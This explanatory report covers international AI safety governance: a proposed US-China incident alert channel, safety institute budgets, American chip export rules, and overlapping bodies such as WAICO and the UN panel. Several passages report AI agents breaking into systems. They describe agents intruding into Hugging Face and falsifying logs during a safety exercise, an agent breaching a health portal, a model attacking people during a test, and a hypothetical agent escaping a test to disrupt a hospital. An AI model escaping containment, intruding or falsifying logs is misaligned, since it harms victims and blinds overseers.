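A government can warn others only about incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that the United States and China would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The United States has some narrower arrangements, such as Anthropic's June promise to report malicious activity and CAISSI's voluntary practices on escaped agents, but these do not amount to the general duty Triolo describes.

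The two governments must also agree on which incidents to report. The September proposal covered threats to national security, while Bessent spoke in November of serious incidents. Triolo suggests that governments could report cases where an agent enters a website or other online system without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that copied a hospital's records without disrupting its work would probably require a warning under Triolo's threshold, but might not under Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, but under a high one they would hear about many incidents from the victim.

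An alert channel between the United States and China needs someone ready to respond at any hour. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither is likely to receive the alerts himself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had not identified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled this privately, but companies and other agencies will still need to know whom to contact.

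The channel also needs people who can read an agent's logs and tell an accident from an attack. Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could provide them. For the United States, CAISI would be an obvious choice because its staff already test models for cyberattacks. But its duty to look for malign influence in Chinese models could make it an awkward partner for Beijing.

Finally, each side must limit what the other can do with a warning. A government might give the technical details to its hackers or publish the warning to embarrass the sender. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two countries could reduce the danger by sending only what the recipient needs to stop the harm and explaining later.

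The US and Chinese armed forces already discuss safety more routinely than the two countries discuss AI. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November to discuss safety at sea and in the air, and reviewed how well both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters. A separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November. An AI channel would have to develop similar habits, and so far it has no published rules that officials could use to review each side's conduct.

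### An agent that crosses a border

An American company could be testing an AI agent in a system it believes is closed when the agent gets onto the internet, enters a Chinese hospital's network, and causes the appointment system to fail, without anyone having ordered the attack. This example is hypothetical, but VOA recounts two incidents with some of the same features. In one, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In the other, according to the Australian government, an OpenAI agent breached a health data portal that the government runs.

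If the company notices first, the warning has to pass through several hands.

| Who tells whom | What could stop or delay the warning |
|---|---|
| The company's security staff tell its managers | The agent has falsified its logs, or nobody is watching them |
| The company tells the American government | It has no duty to report, fears penalties, or does not know which office to call |
| Technical officials tell the American contact for the channel | They cannot agree on whether the incident meets the threshold |
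| The American contact tells the Chinese contact | Officials fear revealing what the agent can do, or a trade dispute has interrupted relations |
| The Chinese contact tells the hospital and its regulator | The government keeps the warning secret, or cannot identify the affected system |

If the hospital notices first, it tells Chinese officials, who ask the American government whether the activity came from an American AI agent. The government then has to find out which company was responsible, perhaps from a few internet addresses and the time of the intrusion. If developers have no duty to report incidents, the government may have to telephone each one and hope for an honest answer.

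The first message could be short. The hospital needs to know when the agent entered, which systems it reached, and whether it has stopped. It also needs to know which flaw the agent used, or someone else may get in the same way. Sharing the flaw is the hardest part for Washington, because American hospitals may use the same software, and describing the flaw before they have repaired it would give China a way into their systems. The two governments could agree in advance to send a temporary defence first, such as an instruction to disconnect a particular service, and to describe the flaw once a repair is available.

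A prompt warning also helps the recipient to judge whether the intrusion was an accident. Suppose that Chinese officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. They expect a warning within a day after 60% of accidents, but after only 10% of deliberate attacks, when the attacker sends one as cover. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an accident once a warning arrives is:

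(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

If no warning comes, the probability falls to 31%. If American companies often fail to report, so that a warning follows only 20% of accidents, a warning raises the probability of an accident to just 67%, and silence lowers it only slightly, to 47%. These percentages are invented, but they show why weak domestic reporting would weaken the channel abroad. A good channel also carries a risk. Because silence is then stronger evidence against an accident, a company that conceals one could make its own government look like an attacker.

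Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly. An incident affecting only a hospital's appointment system would probably not need to reach them. But officials may not know at first how far an AI agent has spread, so they would need the authority to alert their leaders before they have a full explanation.

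It is much less clear which government to warn about an agent if it runs on an open-weight model. The model's developer may be in China, while the person operating the agent is in a third country and using rented computers in a fourth. The developer may have no logs and no way to switch the agent off. Incidents with closed models can also involve more than one country, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test that AISI was running. A channel that assigned responsibility only by the developer's nationality would send some warnings to a government that could neither explain the incident nor stop it. The Singapore Consensus recommends research on ways to identify agents and trace their actions, but until such tools are common, Washington and Beijing may first have to ask each other whose agent caused an incident.

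## Money, computing power and skilled people

Testing a model before it causes harm and tracing a runaway agent both require specialists and computing power, and few countries have enough of either. A government can approve an institute's budget within a year, but training evaluators and building data centres take much longer, so countries that have invested heavily in universities and technology start well ahead.

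### Budgets and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It has priority access to computing worth more than £1 billion. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, calls AISI the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models and says its American equivalent, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, so the column's figure may be out of date.

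| Institute | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |
| CAISI (United States) | $10 million a year, according to Mint | – |
| EU AI Office | – | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | – |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India | – | – |
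| Kenya | – | A permanent evaluation team of unknown size |

A dash marks a missing figure, though the government concerned may well publish one. The figures shown are hard to compare because many of the AI Office's staff enforce a law instead of testing models, and CAISI can call on the rest of NIST and on the security agencies. Even so, AISI's budget is at least eight times the reported American one, although the United States has most of the leading developers.

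Turning a budget into working capacity also takes time. In July 2026 a new British government abolished AISI's department and moved its work into a larger one. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the new organisation to take 12 months to settle, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure AISI could keep up its momentum.

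### Who has the computers

An institute that tests a closed model usually sends its questions to the developer's computers, so it needs permission and money more than hardware. To test an open-weight model independently, it has to run the model on chips it owns or rents. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Retraining the model to see whether its safeguards can be removed takes more chips, as does running thousands of long agent tasks at once. But a basic test needs far fewer chips than the many thousands that companies use to train a frontier model.

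*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) found that at the end of 2024, nine large cloud companies offered customers AI chips in only a little over 30 countries, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the sites. The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and government-owned supercomputers, and it is now two years old. It probably understates how many countries could run a test, but ownership is too concentrated for those omissions to explain.

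Having data centres in a country doesn't necessarily help its government test AI systems, because foreign companies can install the chips and rent all of them to customers abroad. Thailand attracted $9 billion of data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025 and Malaysia $4 billion, according to UN figures in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, but neither country has an institute in the Network.

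Political division may widen these differences. Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model an economy in which AI depends on equipment and investment from abroad. Political distance makes that investment more expensive:

κ = κ₀(1 + γG)

G is the political distance between two countries, from 0 to 1, and κ₀ is the friction on cross-border investment between fully aligned countries. γ measures how strongly friction responds to distance. If γ is 1, friction is twice as high between the most distant countries as between the closest. In the model, losses grow faster than political distance and fall hardest on countries that lag in AI, because they need foreign capital and technology to catch up. Toledo and Montes-Rojas assumed that distance increases friction, so their model is better evidence of which countries would lose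 most than of how much any country has already lost. The model also doesn't cover public testing, which needs far less equipment than an AI industry does.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, announced a rule to close that route. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

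Much of the rule concerns data centres outside the United States that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Anyone supplying such a data centre with advanced chips needs a licence if it gives those companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates TPP for each chip and adds up the results:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

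National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, each scoring 15,832, would cross the threshold. 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would be enough.

A separate licence requirement covers Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be diverted to China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips or servers to these countries, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, officials will judge other applications case by case and consider how well each country enforces its own export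 controls. BIS can add countries to the list.

Singapore is the only one of the five with an institute in the Network, and that institute ran many of the main tests in the agent exercise of July 2025. Unless another exemption applies, a supplier would need an American licence to sell the institute even two new servers. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that the rule affects research institutes and government-backed AI projects that want to own their chips, but matters less to those that rent from American cloud companies. The institute can therefore probably continue testing, but the rule gives it a reason to rent American companies' computers, which would give Washington more influence over its work.

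For a country that wants to start an institute, such as Malaysia or Brazil, renting is also easier at first because it costs less than buying servers and lets a new team begin within days. But tests of dangerous abilities would run on a foreign company's machines, under rules that a foreign government can change. Adan and colleagues' distinction between deciding what to test and controlling the computers applies here too, since an institute could gain more say over its tests while losing control of the computers.

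The rule could also complicate cooperation with China. Suppose Singapore opened a small neutral laboratory with 16 H100s, where Chinese developers could have their models tested. It would be far below the new threshold, but BIS says an older rule already covers data centres where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. If BIS treated the developer, rather than the institute, as the user, a laboratory that mostly tested one Chinese company's models might need a licence however few chips it had.

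It is too early to know how strictly officials will apply the rule. Companies and governments can comment on it until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Financial Times reported in November that two server makers, Super Micro and Dell, had told buyers in the four Southeast Asian countries to expect delays. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said his government had not confirmed that deliveries had stopped. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, promised on 1 December that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. A public testing institute should qualify as trustworthy more easily than most buyers, but it would still have to wait for US officials to decide.

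Farrell and Newman's theory predicts that friendly countries will face this sort of pressure and that other states will look for substitutes. In CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*, Liu Han-Wei, a law professor in Singapore, expects the rule to strengthen China's determination to develop its own chips. If Chinese chips become good enough for export, countries on the American list may be able to equip a laboratory with them, though they would still depend on a foreign supplier.

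### Where the specialists come from

AISI hired people with rare experience. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so some of these people could join the government without moving. A country with no frontier developer and few AI researchers has to persuade specialists to move there or train its own, whom companies abroad may then hire.

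The best-known count of where AI researchers study and work covers the whole field, not safety specifically. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American think tank MacroPolo, examined researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those it ranked in roughly the top fifth of the field, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American laboratories therefore relied on people whose early education was paid for by other countries, including China, their main rival. Safety researchers may be distributed differently, and data from one conference in 2022 can't show what has happened since.

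American immigration policy has made that supply less predictable. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students could come. In September he imposed a $100,000 payment, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use. A large company can pay that for a researcher it badly wants, but a university or a small safety organisation often can't. Some of the people kept out may go to Britain, Canada or Singapore instead, so other members of the Network could gain researchers whom America loses.

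Government institutes have a smaller pool of candidates than companies do, because work on classified material usually requires security vetting and often citizenship. The institutes' move towards national security has probably increased the number of such posts. An institute may therefore be short of staff even in a city with many qualified foreigners. Joint research can make up for some of this, because foreign specialists can contribute to a paper without joining a government. In co-authorship data from Bucknall and colleagues, China was American safety researchers' main foreign partner, but the data end before the first AI safety institutes and the recent visa changes, so they don't show how closely the two research communities work together now.

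An institute needs local knowledge as well as technical degrees. The agent exercise needed people who understood both Kiswahili and local forms of fraud. Kenya could supply them, but AISI could not easily have hired them in London. That expertise gives a poorer country something to offer the Network, but it doesn't give the country's staff the skills to run a model.

### Training for developing countries

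China has made the largest recent offer with a published number. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a day after the agreement founding WAICO was signed, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training and seminar places for developing countries. The Greek technology publication Infocom reports that he also offered to work with regional bodies in Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa. If 130 countries shared the places equally, each would get about 38. An evaluation team can have fewer people than that, so the offer could matter a great deal to a country that used its places to train testers.

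Whether it can do so depends on what the courses teach. A week-long seminar on using AI in farming would not help anyone run a safety test. Longer courses on Chinese open-weight models could be very useful, because an institute can study those models without a developer's permission. Trainees might also learn to work mainly with Chinese tools, just as Kenya's staff learned on a platform that other members of the Network controlled. A government can learn little from the number of training places about whether its staff will be able to work alone afterwards.

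Training is one of the few AI subjects on which the United States and China have supported the same text. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution that the United States supported. It calls for more help for developing countries to build their AI capacity, but such resolutions don't oblige anyone to pay. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since proposed a voluntary fund, which would depend on the same rich governments and companies that now choose their own partners. A common fund would be worth more to a small country than the money alone, because the country could accept training without appearing to choose between Washington and Beijing.

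The Network offers slower training, in which institutes learn by taking part in tests, as Kenya's did. But only members get this experience, and the gap in published joint tests suggests that they have had fewer chances recently.

### One shared facility or several

The cost of a test facility depends partly on how many institutes share it. In the following illustration, the fixed cost of the building, computers and core staff is F a year. Ten institutes that share one facility spend F in total. If they split into two groups of five with a facility each, they spend 2F, and if each builds its own they spend 10F. With an invented value of £20 million for F, the costs are:

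| Arrangement | Total fixed cost | Cost to each institute |
|---|---|---|
| One shared facility | £20 million | £2 million |
| Two groups, one facility each | £40 million | £4 million |
| Ten separate facilities | £200 million | £20 million |

AISI could pay £20 million a year from its present budget. Canada's institute, whose budget averages C$10 million a year, could afford only a share of a common facility. Separation would therefore usually leave the richest institutes testing models and the others reading their reports, rather than produce ten facilities.

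Duplication is still worth paying for if the second facility finds flaws that the first one missed. Suppose each has a 20% chance of overlooking a dangerous flaw and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both overlook it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If an overlooked flaw would cause damage worth L, the second facility saves 0.16L on average and is worth building if it costs less than that. A third reduces the chance from 4% to 0.8%, which saves only another 0.032L. Most of the benefit comes from the second facility, and ten would be hard to justify on these grounds.

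The benefit shrinks if both facilities use the same methods. Suppose that in 10% of cases a fault in a shared method hides the flaw from both, and that each facility's overall chance of missing it is still 20%. The chance that both miss it is then about 11%, rather than 4%. Two rival groups with different methods might do better than two friendly ones that copied each other's tests, but only if they shared what they found. If one group discovers the flaw and keeps it secret, the other still has a 20% chance of missing it, and together they have spent 2F for little extra protection.

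A second facility also protects against political trouble. If ten institutes share one laboratory in the United States and a new order bars foreigners from using it, the nine foreign ones have to stop at once. A laboratory elsewhere could continue, but only with models it was still allowed to use. In June 2026, an extra laboratory in London could have continued testing open-weight models, but it would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5.

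### Whether rivalry raises spending

Rivalry might also increase funding, because governments spend more on things they believe they can't safely get from others. There is some evidence of this in Britain, where the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the wider package partly as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, and quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas". The announcement came less than two weeks after news that Washington had dropped its request to hold back models from AISI.

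The size of the increase is uncertain because the Treasury did not say how many years the money covers. Over three years, £120 million would add £40 million a year, or about 60% of AISI's present funding. Over five years, it would add a little over a third. The earlier rise is also hard to measure. Mint reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The two figures may describe the same money, since £240 million is roughly three and a half years of that budget.

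Governments also had reasons other than rivalry to spend more. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, links Britain's announcement to the year's security incidents, including an OpenAI model's intrusion into an Australian government website. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. These dangers would have justified a larger testing budget even without geopolitical rivalry. The industry group techUK had also asked for the increase.

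Much of Britain's new money went to programmes other than AISI, which receives 29% of the £415 million that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists for AI security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents caused by rogue agents. The largest item is a biosecurity programme with a new £100 million laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The plan is meant to reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology, but it relies on two American companies for support worth up to twice the laboratory's own funding. If Washington restricted the models again, those credits might buy much less.

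The American figures suggest that rivalry does not always raise testing budgets. The United States is more deeply involved in the rivalry with China than any other member of the Network, yet if Mint's figure is current, CAISI's funding has not risen since 2024. Some of the money may have gone to security agencies that don't publish what they spend on testing models. A bill that a House committee advanced in 2026 would authorise funding for CAISI, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending act.

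## Competing and overlapping international bodies

Rivalry can increase the number of international bodies as well as test facilities. When a dissatisfied state founds a new body, the old one's members rarely close it. Since 2023 governments have created a series of AI summits, two scientific assessments, a UN forum and an organisation in Shanghai, in addition to the Network. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a 2025 inventory of over a hundred bodies that deal with AI in some way.

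Rivalry did not cause all of this growth, but it affects how the new bodies' results are used. Like the Network, these bodies cannot order a company to change or delay a model, so their results have an effect only if others choose to adopt them.

### The summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to commission an expert report on the science. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls Britain's decision to include China prudent, because wide participation on some issues can moderate competition on others.

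China also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 other countries and the EU supported. The summit still produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model reached them. Many later did so. A smaller group of governments agreed in Seoul to connect their institutes, which led to the Network.

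About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, including all three that had refused to endorse an earlier text. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. During the summit, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but his government still endorsed the declaration.

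| Summit | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States and China were on the same list of signatories again a year after Paris, so the refusals do not show a steady drift into two camps. But a long list of signatures is poor evidence of uptake, because governments sign most easily when a text requires little of them. The promises companies made in Seoul are better evidence, and a Chinese company made one even though China did not join the ministers' statement.

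### Two assessments of the same science

The report that governments commissioned at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Britain pays for it, and AISI provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to each edition, which summarises the evidence on what general-purpose models can do, which risks they create and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

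About 30 countries and international organisations, including China, backed the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the first edition but refused to back the second. Bengio and his colleagues could publish without American approval, but the refusal made it easier to ignore their findings for the US government, which has more influence than any other government over the companies the report is mostly about.

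The UN assessment has broader support. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without opposition. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the panel's 40 members, but the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats argued that the UN was overreaching.

The panel's members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They review existing research, exclude military uses, and may inform policy but not prescribe it. They released their first assessment on 1 July 2026, the week before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. Finlay, who co-led the session on safe and trustworthy AI, wants to link the panel with the Network's institutes. Both would benefit, because the panel cannot test models and the Network does not represent most of the world. But the institutes could share only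 what companies and their own governments allowed, and the panel would publish for 193 states, including the rivals from whom some results are being withheld.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, is more sceptical about the UN. He finds that little of substance has happened there on AI regulation, that the panel and the Dialogue cannot produce binding law, and that nobody is discussing a treaty.

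The two assessments cover many of the same topics and share people. Bengio sits on the UN panel and chairs the other report. As with the Singapore Consensus, agreement between the two is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by Yicai (2026), said WAICO had 38 founding members.

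According to Magliveras's article-by-article account of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without the technology, and address risks together. Its functions include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, providing training, supporting open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. He lists no power to test models or demand information from developers.

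WAICO's Council, which includes all the members, makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present to meet. It tries to reach consensus, but if it fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. If only the required 26 of the 38 members attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision, which is less than half the membership. A large state could therefore be outvoted, which is one reason to doubt that the United States would accept the invitation to join that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, made in November. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers regard WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of AI and chips.

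WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. Companies, individuals and other organisations may also give money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. The condition about distorting aims would matter if WAICO ever judged the safety of its donors' models.

The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin with three members, hold a meeting with two and make a decision with one vote. One vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. But he is right that an organisation with 38 signatures might have only a few states bound by its rules.

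China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, 2026). Twelve days later, Vesti (2026) reported that the Russian government had accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China. This brings the total to two of the three ratifications needed. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Although its members have signed the agreement, WAICO will not legally exist without a third ratification.

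Its members have met despite this. At a first summit in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Another Iranian official called for action against the military use of AI, which is outside WAICO's remit. The proposed department is the closest WAICO has come to safety work so far, though work on AI ethics need not include testing models. The Chinese foreign ministry says the organisation will concentrate on practical cooperation and training for developing countries.

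### Who belongs to what

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, lists WAICO's first 37 signatories. The table lists them alongside the Network's members and counts Russia as part of Asia, as SESEC does.

| Region | Signed WAICO's agreement on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July | Network members |
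|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | Japan, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, **Kenya**, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | **Kenya** |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | – |
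| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | European Union, France, United Kingdom |
| North America and Oceania | – | – | Australia, Canada, United States |

Kenya is the only state on both lists, although the 38th signatory could be a second. India hosted the 2026 summit but belongs to neither group.

The founders of WAICO are not all adversaries of the United States, so the almost complete separation between its membership and the Network's may not be a division into blocs. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, and many of the others are poor countries that nobody had invited to join the Network. For these states, WAICO may be an addition rather than a replacement. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also on the American list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, and an organisation that offers access to technology is more attractive to countries whose other suppliers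 have become less reliable.

Kenya's position could be valuable because its institute has helped design tests in the Network, and its officials could explain those methods to WAICO's other members or raise those members' concerns with AISI. This is a lot to ask of one team with no known computing power of its own. Kenya also has to consider how Washington and Beijing would react if it passed on anything sensitive.

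### What overlap does to findings

Suppose a government has built a tax service on a foreign model, and an institute then reports that attackers can easily take control of the model. If that institute is the only respected tester, the government must either act or explain why it disagrees. If a second body has described the model as safe, the government can cite that body and do nothing, a practice known as forum shopping. This can happen even when both testers are honest, since they may have used different versions of the model, or one may have tested it with its filters on.

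The more international bodies there are, the more likely a government is to find one that supports the conclusion it wants. If each body has a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one of four will reach it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. However, more bodies are also more likely to notice a real danger. Having more of them makes a government safer if it investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm, but less safe if it waits until all of them agree.

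There is no documented case yet of a government citing WAICO against a finding by one of the Network's institutes, and WAICO has published no findings of its own. Governments' behavior so far is more like selective participation. The United States remained in the Network and endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the membership of the UN panel. It could choose which bodies to engage with without capturing or closing any of them.

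Overlap also takes up experts' time, especially in small countries, where an institute that joins every body may end up doing very little testing. As a hypothetical example, if each international body requires 15 weeks of technical staff time a year for drafting, meetings and travel, four bodies take 60 weeks. An institute with five evaluators who each work 44 weeks a year has 220 weeks available, so it loses 27% of its capacity. An institute with 100 evaluators loses a little over 1%. The real burden is also uneven, because a meeting takes about as long for a delegate from Nairobi as for one from London.

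On the other hand, a single body is easier to obstruct than several. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that when geopolitical friction closes one route to cooperation, others stay open. Two cases support this argument. The International AI Safety Report went ahead after its most powerful backer left, and the Assembly could appoint the UN panel despite American opposition because it needed only a majority. The United States could have blocked the panel under a unanimity rule.

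If one international body can no longer do its job, overlap helps only to the extent that another body can do it instead. Overlap therefore protects discussion and evidence collection much better than access to models. One scientific assessment can largely replace another, because both draw on published research. But when Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, no body abroad could have replaced AISI, because none had the model.

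### Arguments for and against a single system

The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that no single organisation could govern AI, and that a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, was both likely and in some ways preferable. Different bodies can specialise, with one assessing the science while another widens access to the technology. Depending on the subject, governments can include everyone or only a few capable states. They can also use non-binding agreements when a treaty isn't possible.

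The paper also warned that, with nobody in charge, bodies leave gaps, repeat each other's work and make it hard to hold governments to account. Rivals can choose whichever forum favours them or build an alternative that undermines the original. Carnegie cited cyberspace as an example of how far this can go when major powers disagree, and recommended that governments settle shared principles early. WAICO's founding two years later fits the warning about alternatives, though it has not yet undermined an existing body.

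Specialisation has been the slowest benefit to appear. In the 2025 inventory cited by Guey and colleagues, the institutions differed only weakly in what they did. If a dozen bodies all issue principles and none examines unreleased models, they form a regime complex with little division of labour.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats the search for common global rules as a distraction. On this view, hopes for coherence gave way to incompatible national rules in 2025, and the focus should now be on how banks, hospitals, laboratories and city governments use AI. This argument is sensible for adoption, since a hospital in Brazil and one in France can follow different rules for diagnostic software without harming each other. It is much less persuasive for dangerous frontier models, because an agent that escapes from a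 test in one country can attack a hospital in another, whatever rules the second country has adopted. The article is explicitly about adoption, so it is not a case for leaving AI safety institutes divided.

Turbov argues that the world is less divided than talk of an arms race suggests. His team at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents, covering a decade, from what he calls nine major international bodies. He names eight: the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC. The team expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines but found the same priorities across them, including accountability for algorithms, data protection, help for workers, security cooperation, and uses in health and climate policy.

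Turbov's best example is transparency. APEC relies on officials who must approve decisions that AI has influenced. ASEAN wants people to be told when a system affects them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local terms, and the G20 asks for adherence to common principles. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and challenge a decision made with AI. Governments could then recognise each other's safeguards without adopting identical laws.

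The article does not explain how the team chose the documents, who coded them, or what counted as the same priority. These omissions matter because categories as broad as "accountability" will turn up in almost any policy text. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 ethics guidelines, which found that agreement on a few principles concealed wide disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them. Turbov says the bodies reached their priorities independently, but some of the convergence is probably copying, because the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles, as he notes, and many states belong to several of the eight bodies.

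Even if governments agree on what they want from AI governance, the documents cannot show whether any of these bodies has the capacity to deliver it, such as evaluators, computers or access to a model. The priorities Turbov lists also do not include testing frontier models before release. The study is better evidence about mandate, because it suggests that governments would find it fairly easy to agree on a common task. The New Delhi declaration suggests the same.

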